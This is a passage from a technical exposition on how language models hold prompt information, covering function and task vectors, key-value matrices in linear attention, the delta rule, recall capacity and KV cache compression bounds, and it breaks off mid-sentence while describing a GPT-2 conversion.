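Besides influencing later queries, the residual stream can hold enough information from a prompt to determine which task the model performs. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the standard demonstration in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They gave models prompts of worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the prompt so that it no longer demonstrated the task, replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much the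 probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest effect across tasks and, for each task, added up those heads' average outputs to get what they call the *function vector*.

Adding the vector to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the largest model tested, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only items that the model answers correctly when it does see examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'When I think of the word "X", it usually means', GPT-J produced the opposite of X 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

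A *task vector* is similar but comes from the whole residual stream, whereas a function vector combines the outputs of selected heads (*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, 2026). *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses a third method. It ranks heads by how much their output on a task's prompts differs from their expected output on general text, and injects only the difference. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "information", because a part of the output that is the same for every text cannot distinguish one prompt from another.

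In a model with linearised attention, contextual information is stored in the key-value matrices and then read into the residual stream. A head's output is φ(q)ᵀS, divided by the normaliser if there is one, so a function vector is the result of reading the matrices with certain queries. Finding such a vector in the residual stream therefore doesn't show that the information is there instead of in the matrices. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in softmax models. They obtained a separate vector for each example by letting the last token attend only to that example and the final item. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. In linearised attention without a normaliser, a head's output is exactly a sum of contributions from individual tokens. The softmax result is approximate, and the weights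 changed when the examples could exchange information before the last token attended to them.

A vector that a head has read out generally contains less than the matrix it came from. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, worked this out for linear attention on a regression task. Each prompt consists of pairs xᵢ and yᵢ = Wxᵢ, where the matrix W changes from prompt to prompt, and the model has to predict Wx for a new x. The best single layer in effect uses each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value. The transpose of its key-value matrix is then

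Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ = W Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

If the components of the xᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the sum on the right divided by the number of examples approaches the identity matrix as that number grows. The key-value matrix, suitably scaled and transposed, therefore approaches W, so in this simple case the task is literally in the matrix.

Dong and colleagues conjecture that an injected task vector acts as a single example, blended from the original ones. A single example yields a matrix of rank one, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. Such a matrix can map x to y and also y to x only if y is x or −x. Both x and y must be multiples of that one vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice must return x, so c² = 1.

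To test this limit, they gave Llama-7B tasks that run in both directions at once, such as changing each letter to the opposite case. The model scored 100% with ten examples and 55% with the task vector in their place. With the vector, it usually found the right letter but confused the cases. When the task ran in only one direction, the model scored 91% with the vector for capitals and 99% for lower case. The vector also worked nearly as well as the examples on copying (98% against 100%) and fairly well on opposites (73% against 83%), the two tasks they matched to y = x and y = −x.

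The agreement with the theory is good, but Llama-7B is not a linear model. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added to late layers, which suggests that they trigger further non-linear processing. A strict rank-one limit need not hold in such a model. A simpler explanation requires only that a head reads its matrix with one query at a time. For example, the matrix [[0, 1], [1, 0]] swaps (1, 0) and (0, 1). The query (1, 0) returns (0, 1), which gives no information about what the query (0, 1) would have returned.

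A task vector can also work when injected even if the model doesn't need it in an ordinary run. Dong and colleagues trained linear-attention models on prompts with and without an arrow token between x and y. A task vector could form at the arrow, but the models performed nearly the same without it. By the researchers' calculation, task vectors help when training randomly drops tokens, because they act as spare copies of the examples.

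Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found another case where two senses of "in" pick out different attention heads. They presented seven relations, such as opposites and cause and effect, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They then ranked the heads in two ways. One ranking used patching, as Todd and colleagues had done. The other favoured heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the two rankings had no heads in common in their top 20 and only six in their top 100.

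The difference appeared when the team tried to steer the model towards opposites in a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations. For the word "salty", a function vector taken from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points. A vector from the format-independent heads, taken from the same prompts, raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. When the prompt contained no examples, however, vectors of this second type had almost no effect. The heads that encode the relation most cleanly are therefore different from the heads that make the model apply it. Opiełka and colleagues report that *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) likewise found that different ways of prompting for a task lead to different causal representations of it.

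Evidence from recurrent models is thinner. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, searched for function vectors in models of about a billion parameters. In two hybrids, they found the effective vectors mainly in the softmax attention layers. In Mamba2, a recurrent model whose heads each carry a matrix as their state, adding such vectors made little difference. Yet Mamba2 still learned from its context, picking up the new labelling when the researchers consistently swapped the labels in the examples. Information about the examples must have passed through its recurrent layers, although no single added vector reproduced the effect. The team suspects a different mechanism but does not identify one. They also found that function vectors matter more, across architectures, for prompts that test stored knowledge, such as capitals, than for prompts that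 test understanding of a passage.

### Two ways to bracket one product

Even if information from the prompt can only pass through the sums in each layer, one might object to saying that it is in the matrix KᵀV in particular. Since (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV), no experiment on a head's outputs could show that the context was in KᵀV rather than in the scores QKᵀ.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* sets out this equivalence for any matrix that is a sum of outer products, and applies it to ordinary trained weights. Gradient descent changes a layer's weight matrix by adding the outer product of an error signal eₜ and the input xₜ that the layer received at step t. After T steps the layer computes

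Wx = W₀x + Σₜ (xₜ·x) eₜ

where W₀ is the matrix before training. The left side describes a layer with knowledge stored in its weights. The right side describes a layer that compares x with every training input it has ever received and adds up their error signals, weighted by similarity. Both descriptions are correct. The paper uses the right-hand one to interpret networks, because raw weights are hard to read while the similarities point to individual training examples. In this form nothing is ever forgotten, and what looks like forgetting is a failure of retrieval.

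A prompt in linearised attention can also be described in these two ways, as a matrix or as attention scores, and the scores may well be more useful for interpretation. But the scores depend on the next query, and only the matrix exists before that query arrives. The matrix should therefore be compared with the list of the prompt's keys and values. Similarly, a trained network still has its weights after the training data are gone.

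The list of key-value pairs determines the matrix, but different lists can produce the same one. Any 64-by-64 matrix is a sum of at most 64 outer products, so the matrix left by a prompt of 10,000 tokens could also have come from 64 well-chosen pairs. In a single layer without a normaliser, the lost detail can never affect the output. Suppose two prompts leave the matrices A and B and give the same output for every query. Then φ(q)ᵀ(A − B) = 0 for every q, so A must equal B if the feature-mapped queries span the space. In that case, the matrix holds exactly as much about the prompt as can be recovered from the layer's outputs. If the trained model's feature-mapped queries don't span the space, the matrix holds more than the model can use.

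### Swapping and splitting

Two changes to the running example show how the matrix and the scores differ in what they register.

The original prompt pairs the key (1, 0) with the value (2, 0) and the key (0, 1) with the value (0, 3). Swapping the values pairs (1, 0) with (0, 3) and (0, 1) with (2, 0). If the keys were names and the values were cities, this would be like changing "Anna is in Rome and Ben is in Oslo" to "Anna is in Oslo and Ben is in Rome". The set of keys and the set of values stay the same. The scores also stay the same because they depend only on queries and keys. For example, the query (1, 0) still scores 1 against the key (1, 0) and 0 against the other. The normaliser's sum stays at (1, 1). But the matrix changes from [[2, 0], [0, 3]] to [[0, 3], [2, 0]], and the answer to the query (1, 0) changes from (2, 0) to (0, 3).

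The matrix therefore records which value belongs to which key, and none of the keys, values or scores contains this on its own. The swap is the best argument for Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the interaction of keys and values deserves study, because a researcher who looked only at the scores could not tell the two prompts apart.

Splitting a token into two with the same key has the opposite effect, since it changes the scores but can leave the matrix unchanged. If (1, 0) → (2, 0) becomes two tokens that each have the value (1, 0), the scores for the query (1, 0) are 1, 1 and 0 instead of 1 and 0. The unnormalised output is still (2, 0), and the output for any other query is also unchanged. The two contexts can therefore be told apart from the scores but not from the layer's output. A more extreme example adds two tokens with the key (1, 0) and the values (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both get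 a score of 1 from the query (1, 0), but their contributions cancel.

The split changes the normaliser's sum from (1, 1) to (2, 1), so in a layer with a normaliser the matrix alone is not a sufficient summary. In a deeper model, the split can matter even without a normaliser. The two new tokens have their own residual streams, from which the next layer computes two separate keys and values, and their combined contribution to that layer may differ from the single token's.

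## What a fixed-size key-value matrix can hold

In the examples so far, the two stored keys were perpendicular, so a query equal to one of them returned only that key's value. A trained head may not retrieve values this exactly, because its matrix has a fixed size, a text can run to thousands of tokens, and their keys may point in similar directions. How much the matrix can hold depends on how much the keys overlap, which rule updates the matrix, and what counts as retrieval.

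### Overlapping keys

Keep the first token of the running example, with key k₁ = (1, 0) and value v₁ = (2, 0). Give the second token the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and its old value v₂ = (0, 3). Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. The two outer products add up to

S = [[2, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 1.8], [0, 2.4]] = [[2, 1.8], [0, 2.4]]

The query k₂ now returns (1.2, 3), which is v₂ + 0.6 v₁. The 0.6 v₁ is *interference*, the error that other stored pairs add to a readout when their keys overlap with the query. Similarly, the query k₁ returns v₁ + 0.6 v₂.

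*Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a readout is exact only if the query is perpendicular to the keys of all other stored pairs. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a head with 128-component keys can store at most 128 pairs without interference. Readouts get gradually worse as more pairs are added. Sliding-window attention instead keeps the pairs from the last few hundred or thousand tokens intact and drops all older ones.

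Information can survive interference. The query (0, 1.25) is perpendicular to k₁ and has a dot product of one with k₂, so it returns exactly (0, 3). Someone who knew both keys could recover both values from S in this way, although a model that queries with k₂ gets a mixture. This recovery works as long as no stored key is a linear combination of the others, which again allows at most d pairs.

### Correcting and forgetting

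A model can reduce interference by checking what the matrix already returns for a key before it writes. Schlag and colleagues proposed this for linear attention in 2021, using the *delta rule*, a learning rule from 1960:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The head reads the matrix with the new key, subtracts the result from the new value, and writes only the difference. The write strength βₜ, usually between 0 and 1, depends on the current token. Models that use this rule are called DeltaNet.

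With the same overlapping keys and full-strength writes (β = 1), k₂ already returns 0.6 v₁ = (1.2, 0) after the first token. The head therefore writes v₂ − 0.6 v₁ = (−1.2, 3) under k₂, and the matrix becomes [[1.28, 1.8], [−0.96, 2.4]]. The query k₂ now returns exactly (0, 3), but k₁ returns (1.28, 1.8), which is 0.64 v₁ + 0.6 v₂. Without the delta rule, k₁ returned all of v₁ plus the same 0.6 v₂, so correcting the newer pair has made the older one less accurate. If the text repeated both pairs, each repetition would shrink the error for k₁ to 36% of its previous size, and the matrix would approach one that returns both values exactly.

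The delta rule is most useful when a text changes a fact. If Anna moves from Rome to Oslo and the same key appears again with a new value, plain addition makes the matrix return the sum of the values for the two cities. At full strength, the delta rule replaces the first value with the second.

A *forget gate* is cruder. Like RetNet's decay factor, it shrinks the whole matrix before each new pair, but the factor αₜ depends on the current token:

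Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

With α = 0.5 at the second token, k₂ returns v₂ + 0.3 v₁, so the gate has halved the interference. It has also halved the first pair, so k₁ now returns 0.5 v₁ + 0.6 v₂. Some models compute one factor per head. Others, such as Kimi Delta Attention, compute a separate factor for each component of the keys, and so for each row of the matrix, and combine the gates with the delta rule. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, point out that both mechanisms stop the matrix from growing without limit and favour recent text.

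### The matrix as a regression statistic

The matrix can work as a lookup table, where each additional pair can interfere with retrieving the others. It can also hold a summary to which every pair contributes.

In the simplest version of Dong and colleagues' regression task, for example, each yᵢ is a single number w·xᵢ, where the vector w changes from prompt to prompt. The key-value matrix is then the single column Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and querying it with x returns Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

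We can now fit w by gradient descent on the squared error ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², starting from w = 0. The gradient at zero is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and the prediction η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). This is the attention output multiplied by a constant, which the trained weights can supply. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) made this connection well known.

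The delta rule has the same origin. In *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive it as one gradient step of size β on the error ½‖Sᵀk − v‖² for the current pair. Plain linear attention in effect computes each pair's step as if the matrix were still zero and adds up the steps, so it cannot take account of what the matrix already contains.

Interference also arises in the statistical problem of recovering w from inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ = w·xᵢ. Suppose w = (2, −1). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the answers 2 and −1, and the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ equals w. The inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) give the answers 2 and 0.4, and the sum is (2.24, 0.32) because the inputs overlap. Recovering w then requires multiplying the sum by the inverse of Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which corrects for the overlap.

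*Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey et al., 2025) shows how training can supply an approximate correction for the usual overlap between inputs. In the model, which the paper solves analytically, the prediction depends on the prompt's examples only through the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which is multiplied by a trained matrix. If that matrix equals the inverse of the inputs' typical covariance, the prediction is close to w·x.

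Training does not always produce this general method. Letey and colleagues drew training prompts from k different vectors w in d dimensions, then compared the model's error on new vectors with its error on familiar ones. With enough training data and long prompts, the extra error on new vectors falls in proportion to 1 − k/d as k increases, reaching zero at k = d. Beyond that point, the model solves new tasks as well as old ones. A transformer with softmax attention and feed-forward layers showed a similarly fast transition on the same problem.

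The thousandth example in such a prompt improves the estimate of w, even though nobody could recover it from the sum. In a prompt that lists a thousand names with their cities, however, each additional name makes the others harder to retrieve. A matrix with ample room for a rule estimated from many examples can therefore be far too small to store a long list of names and cities.

### How many pairs fit

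Even for lists, d is too strict a limit, because a language model rarely has to recover a value exactly. It has to choose a token, so the readout only needs to be closer to the right value than to any other candidate.

Suppose a head with d = 128 has stored 500 random pairs, with keys and values of length one. Querying with one key returns its value plus interference from the other 499 pairs. The interference has a length of about √(500/128) ≈ 2, twice that of the value. But it points in a random direction, so its component along any particular wrong candidate is typically only √500/128 ≈ 0.17. Among 4,096 wrong candidates, the best match scores around 0.6, while the right value scores about 1, so the head usually gets the answer right.

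By this standard, capacity grows roughly with d², the number of entries in the matrix, rather than with d. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Nichani and colleagues that a sum of outer products can store n random pairs when d² is much larger than n(log n)⁴. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives a sharp limit for the best possible matrix, which can hold p pairs as long as p log p stays below d²/2. The proof covers a simplified version of the problem that appears to be equally hard. For d = 128, the formula gives about 1,160 pairs.

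These results assume random keys. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, start from the measured overlaps instead. They consider N pairs and a random feature map with R components, query with the stored keys, and estimate the cosine similarity between the readout for pair i and its true value as

Cᵢ ≈ 1 / √(1 + (N − 1)/R + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ²)

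where Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of keys i and j that the feature map approximates, and j runs over the other pairs. The middle term is noise from having too few features, and a larger matrix reduces it. The last term is overlap between the keys themselves, which remains however large the matrix is. For two keys with a similarity of 0.6 and perpendicular values of equal length, the cosine can't exceed 1/√1.36 ≈ 0.86.

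If the keys hardly overlap, a cosine of 0.95 requires about 9.26 features per pair, so 128 features can hold only 14 pairs. With 500 pairs, the same formula gives a cosine of 0.45, but the head in the calculation above still usually found the right token. A claim about the capacity of a key-value matrix therefore means little unless it specifies the criterion for successful retrieval.

The formula assumes that the values are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues find that when values resemble each other, retrieval depends jointly on how similar the keys are and how similar the values are, which supports Chen and colleagues' suggestion to study the two together. For example, if Anna and Ben have similar keys but both live in Rome, the interference does no harm. The theory closely matched tests on synthetic data, photographs and medical images, but the researchers did not test trained language models.

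### What trained models recall

*Associative recall* means retrieving an item from earlier in the text using a partial cue, and linear-attention models have long been worse at it than softmax models. According to Sieberling and colleagues, Jelassi and colleagues established in 2024 that a model with a fixed-size state cannot copy texts beyond a certain length. This is because a state of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ texts, and there are more possible texts than that once they are long enough. But the limit is high, since a layer with 130,000 16-bit numbers could in principle distinguish all sequences of about 140,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

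Arora and colleagues introduced a more practical test in 2023. In multi-query associative recall, the text lists random pairs of tokens, then repeats the first token of each pair, and the model has to supply the second. Lindqvist and Orvieto used it in November 2026 to measure how much a state can hold when the model is trained specifically for this task. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, plain linear attention and DeltaNet recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, at state sizes of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. Varying the parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million at a fixed state size made little difference. Accuracy fell smoothly as they added pairs, as one would expect from interference.

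Quadrupling the vocabulary raised the requirement only to 36 numbers per pair. This agrees with *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), which finds that the required state size grows in proportion to the number of facts but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. At 32 numbers per pair, a 128-by-128 matrix holds 512 pairs, which is close to the load in the calculation above and less than half the theoretical limit for the best possible matrix.

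Lindqvist and Orvieto then predicted that one layer of the size they use in language models would recall about 3,600 pairs. They trained such layers on texts of 16,000 tokens containing 4,096 pairs. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of them and plain linear attention 3,018.

Training considerably affects these figures. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), recall also rose with state size in a gated model, but plain linear attention failed at every size tested, even with only 16 pairs.

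Ordinary language models recall far less than these layers. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained four linear-attention models and a softmax model, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens of web text. They looked for *rare repeated bigrams*, pairs of adjacent tokens that are rare overall but have already occurred in the same text. A model that can look up the earlier occurrence can easily predict the pair's second token. They also tracked second mentions of rare single tokens. The table shows how much higher the linear models' prediction loss is than the softmax model's. A difference of 0.69 nats means that the linear model gives the right token half the probability that the softmax model does.

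| Tokens | Additional loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| All tokens except rare repeated bigrams | −0.02 to +0.04 |
| Rare repeated bigrams | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Second mention of a rare token, 512 or more tokens later, after a new preceding token | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| The same, after the same preceding token | 0.52 to 0.85 |

The deficit therefore occurs mainly when an exact cue points to something far back in the text, and it can easily go unnoticed in question answering. The researchers replaced the answers in a set of documents and checked whether the models gave the new ones. With ordinary questions, softmax attention produced the new answer in 16.4% of cases and Kimi Delta Attention in 14.4%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the figures were 73.8% and 60.3%.

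Copying shows how much of this depends on training. When a 2,048-token passage was repeated, the softmax model predicted 95.4% of the repeated tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy was around 50%, hardly better than without the first copy. After further training on copying alone, the same model with the same state size reached 99.8%, but its accuracy on text it had not seen before fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

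Models leave this capacity unused partly because it rarely helps them predict ordinary text. Rare repeated bigrams made up only 1.7% of the tokens in the sample. The gates may also prevent models from using it. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, plain linear attention got 3,743 right and Kimi Delta Attention got 1,988. Many of the gates in Kimi Delta Attention did not stay close to one after training, so the layer kept erasing information that was needed later.

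In the last fifth of training, they therefore inserted repeated sentences into the text and gave more weight to tokens that the model predicted much better with a long context than with a short one. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points across the linear models. The loss on distant rare bigrams fell to that of the softmax model with standard training, though general prediction became slightly worse. Results on finding a single hidden fact in a long text were less consistent, and accuracy collapsed on some tasks. Softmax models also benefited from the new training, so it does not remove every difference between the architectures.

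Under standard training, a larger state evidently still helps, even when the model does not use it well. Sieberling and colleagues gave each token a second key, which multiplies the size of the state while adding few parameters. With a state four times as large, a 400-million-parameter model's average score on six recall tasks rose from 26.2% to 31.1%, compared with 41.6% for a transformer.

### Low-rank states

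The matrix's singular values can also show whether it has unused capacity. They measure how strongly the matrix responds to queries in different directions, so if a few are large and many are small, the stored content lies mostly in a few directions. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) uses the *effective rank*, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. For the matrix [[2, 0], [0, 3]], the effective rank is (4 + 9)/9 ≈ 1.44 out of a possible 2. The matrices in trained models often have a low effective rank for their size.

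A matrix that stretches some directions more than others is sensitive to errors in the query. If the query points in a direction the matrix stretches less and the error in one it stretches more, the relative error is larger in the readout than in the query. For [[2, 0], [0, 3]], the relative error grows by a factor of at most 1.5. Nazari and Rusch show that this worst-case factor must increase as the effective rank falls.

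They also removed half of the components of the keys and queries in a gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters, which halved every key-value matrix, and then briefly trained the model further. Average accuracy on standard tasks fell only from 59.4% to 58.0%, and choosing the components at random gave nearly the same result, 57.8%. But when the model had to find a fact hidden in a text of 4,096 tokens, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 61.9%. The removed components had helped with recall, which ordinary text seldom tests.

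Heads with low-rank matrices can also matter more than heads with high-rank ones. In Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model with 128-by-128 matrices, Sun, Zhang and colleagues found two groups of linear-attention heads of about equal size. The matrices in one group soon approached full rank as the text went on, while those in the other stayed at low rank. The same heads fell into each group for natural language, code and mathematics, so the division seems to come from the trained weights rather than the prompt. The low-rank heads were indispensable for reasoning, while removing redundant high-rank heads reduced cache memory by 38.9% with little loss of accuracy.

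This is compatible with Nazari and Rusch's findings, because the two teams measure rank differently. Sun, Zhang and colleagues count every singular value above one ten-thousandth of the largest. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.01 has full rank by their count but an effective rank of 1.01 by Nazari and Rusch's measure. Researchers can't determine what the stored directions mean from either measure.

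### Hybrid models in use

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter hybrid model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers (model card, Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*). Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes the model as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from the year before. Moonshot's previous trillion-parameter model used softmax attention in every layer (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026).

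Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026 as a preview of the Qwen4 architecture. PyTorchKR's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) explains that the model combines gated DeltaNet layers with sparse attention. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in the first days of December. This model has the latest Qwen architecture, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), so it presumably uses the same combination.

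The matrices may matter less for recall in such models. Nazari and Rusch also halved the matrices of Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter hybrid Qwen3.5, and it still found every hidden fact at 4,096 tokens. Its score on a broader set of long-context tasks fell only from 93.9% to 93.6%. They suspect that the softmax layers preserve exact access to distant tokens. If so, failing to find a fact in a hybrid's key-value matrices would not show that the model had lost it.

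## Whether the claim carries over to softmax attention

Softmax attention has no key-value matrix, yet most language models use it in at least some of their layers. For these layers, Chen and colleagues' suggestion about keys and values contains two claims. The first is that a model keeps its context in keys and values, which is true of both kinds of attention because the input's tokens can access the prompt only through them. The second is that a fixed-size summary of those keys and values is enough. This is true of linearised attention by construction, since later tokens receive only that summary. Whether it is true of a softmax model is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the task and on how sharply the model attends to single tokens.

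### Why there is no finite matrix

If a feature map φ has D components, the similarities it gives between any queries and keys form a table of rank at most D, because the table is the product of a matrix with D columns and one with D rows. With the exponential, the rank can exceed D, however large D is. If a text has D + 1 tokens whose queries and keys have a single component, with the values 0, 1, 2 and so on up to D, the row for query i contains the successive powers of eⁱ, starting with 1. Because eⁱ differs from row to row, the rows are linearly independent and the table has rank D + 1.

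The power series of the exponential shows what a finite map leaves out. With x for the raw score q·k/√d,

eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …

Each power of x is a dot product of features. For queries and keys with two components a and b, scaled so that their dot product is x, the terms up to degree two come from the map

φ(a, b) = (1, a, b, a²/√2, ab, b²/√2)

In general, a map for the terms up to degree t has C(d+t, t) features, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n. *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to algorithms from the 1980s. The table gives the numbers for a head with 64-component keys and values, leaving out the normaliser. The head's KV cache holds 128 numbers per token.

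| Highest degree | Features | Entries in the key-value matrix | Tokens in a KV cache of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 4,160 | 33 |
| 2 | 2,145 | 137,280 | 1,073 |
| 3 | 47,905 | 3.07 million | 23,953 |
| 4 | 814,385 | 52.1 million | 407,193 |

At degree two, the matrix therefore takes as much memory as a cache of about 1,070 tokens. For any shorter text, the cache is smaller, and it is exact.

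The degree-two approximation is also poor wherever attention is sharp. For a raw score of 1 it gives 2.5 instead of 2.72, which is tolerable. For a score of 5 it gives 18.5 instead of 148, so a strongly matching token loses most of its advantage. For a score of −3 it gives 2.5 instead of 0.05, which is more than it gives for a score of zero. Getting within 1% of the exponential at a score of 10 requires a series of degree 18, and a 64-component head would then need more than 10¹⁷ features.

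A model trained from scratch can use a similarity other than the exponential. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (Gelada, Buckman and colleagues, 2025) uses a power of the dot product. At degree two, this keeps only the squared term of the exponential's series, which takes 2,080 features for a 64-component head. Changing the power changes the size of the state without adding parameters. In the paper's long-context training experiments, these models learned from context better than models with softmax or ordinary linear attention. The size of the series is therefore an obstacle to copying softmax attention, which matters when drawing conclusions about existing softmax models.

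### The KV cache as the exact counterpart

The conversion theorem does have an exact counterpart for softmax attention. For a later token with query q, a prompt with keys k′ⱼ and values v′ⱼ adds one term to the numerator of the head's output and one to the divisor:

N(q) = Σⱼ exp(q·k′ⱼ/√d) v′ⱼ

Z(q) = Σⱼ exp(q·k′ⱼ/√d)

The prompt affects the head only through these two functions of the query, N and Z. In linearised attention, both are linear in φ(q), so a matrix can store N and a vector can store Z. In softmax attention, the straightforward way to store them is to keep the list of keys and values from which they are computed.

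That list is the KV cache. Together, the caches of all heads and layers hold everything the model needs from the prompt, so reloading them before each new input is an exact conversion. Unlike the context bias, the cache grows with the prompt. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes the cache as the model's working memory of the past.

The best argument for studying keys and values together also holds for softmax attention. If Anna and Ben exchange cities, as in the earlier example, a softmax head computes identical scores for the two prompts but returns different outputs. Its cache records the pairing directly, by storing each value beside its key.

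A cache can be larger than necessary. If two tokens have the same key, one entry with double weight and the average of their values can replace them without changing the output. It is harder to say whether a summary could be much smaller than the cache for ordinary text.

### Lower bounds on compression

The rank argument rules out a key-value matrix that reproduces softmax attention, but not every other kind of fixed-size summary. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, any method that computes softmax attention over n tokens needs memory proportional to n times d, provided d is at least of order log n. The same limit applies if the method only has to get each component of the output right to within a constant factor. No method can therefore guarantee using less memory than storing every key and value, except by a constant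 factor.

The proof uses attention as a storage device. A sender has a table of bits with n rows and d columns and feeds the method one token per row. Each token's value is its row, and its key is almost perpendicular to all the other keys. The sender then passes the method's memory to a receiver who wants one particular bit. The receiver queries with a large multiple of the matching key. Softmax puts nearly all its weight on that token, so the receiver can read the row from the output. With 10,000 tokens and keys that overlap by at most 0.1, a query 18.4 times as long as the key puts at least 99.6% of the weight on the right token. Because the receiver could have asked for any bit in the table, the memory must hold a number of bits proportional to nd.

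Attending to only one token per query does not save memory, because the method has to prepare its memory before that token is known. Haris and Onak prove more generally that sparse attention alone does not reduce the memory needed. A fixed pattern, such as a window covering only the most recent tokens, does reduce it.

Real texts may be easier to compress than such tables. *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention*, by Chen, Feng and colleagues, relates the memory needed to how sharp attention can get. If queries and keys have length at most r and the head doesn't scale their dot products, the highest possible score is r². The memory needed for an error tolerance ε then grows roughly as e^(r²)/ε, until it reaches the length of the text, so the context compresses better when attention is blunt.

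When attention is blunt, their method stores a sum of low-degree features, like the matrix counted above, and a small sample of the original tokens to account for the higher powers. The best summary known for this case is therefore a key-value matrix plus a short KV cache, which resembles the hybrid models that engineers found by experiment.

The worst case has little bearing on current models, as the same group points out in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Queries and keys in these models often have lengths of 15 to 20, with d = 128. Even at a length of 15, the worst-case formula requires some 430 million tokens, far more than any text the models read. But this figure assumes that a query can point in exactly the same direction as a key. The group measured the angles in three models with about 8 billion parameters, on texts of 8,000 to 256,000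 tokens. Excluding the first token, which attracts attention whatever it contains, queries and keys were never closely aligned.

With the measured angles, the exponent shrinks to about 0.6 of its worst-case value. That still gives around 150,000 tokens at a length of 15, before constant factors, so the new bound does not guarantee a saving on most texts. The more useful result is that a uniformly random sample of tokens does nearly as well as the best possible selection over much of the range found in practice. If no token can take a large share of the attention, a random sample represents the rest well. These bounds apply to methods that keep a weighted subset of tokens, and the group notes that they do not cover other encodings, such as storing each number with fewer bits. They therefore do not set a limit for a key-value matrix.

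Haverbeck and colleagues compare methods of summarising the cache that must work for any future queries with methods that use information about which queries are likely. Once attention can pick out single tokens, no method without this information can guarantee a smaller error than random sampling, even if the cache is highly redundant. Using the information can reduce the error considerably. For example, a short summary is enough if a text contains a few important tokens among thousands of similar ones and most queries attend to the important ones, but not if the queries could attend to any of thousands of distinct tokens.

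A linearised layer also has to write its matrix before the query arrives. But its feature map and projections were trained on many typical queries, so what it writes is partly suited to the queries that are likely to follow. This may be why matrices work much better in practice than the worst case would suggest, and why they do worst when the query is for an arbitrary detail.

### The conversion of GPT-2

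Chen and colleagues tried an approximate version of their conversion on GPT-2. They kept softmax attention among the input's own tokens and used a feature map only for the prompt. Without positions, a head then computes

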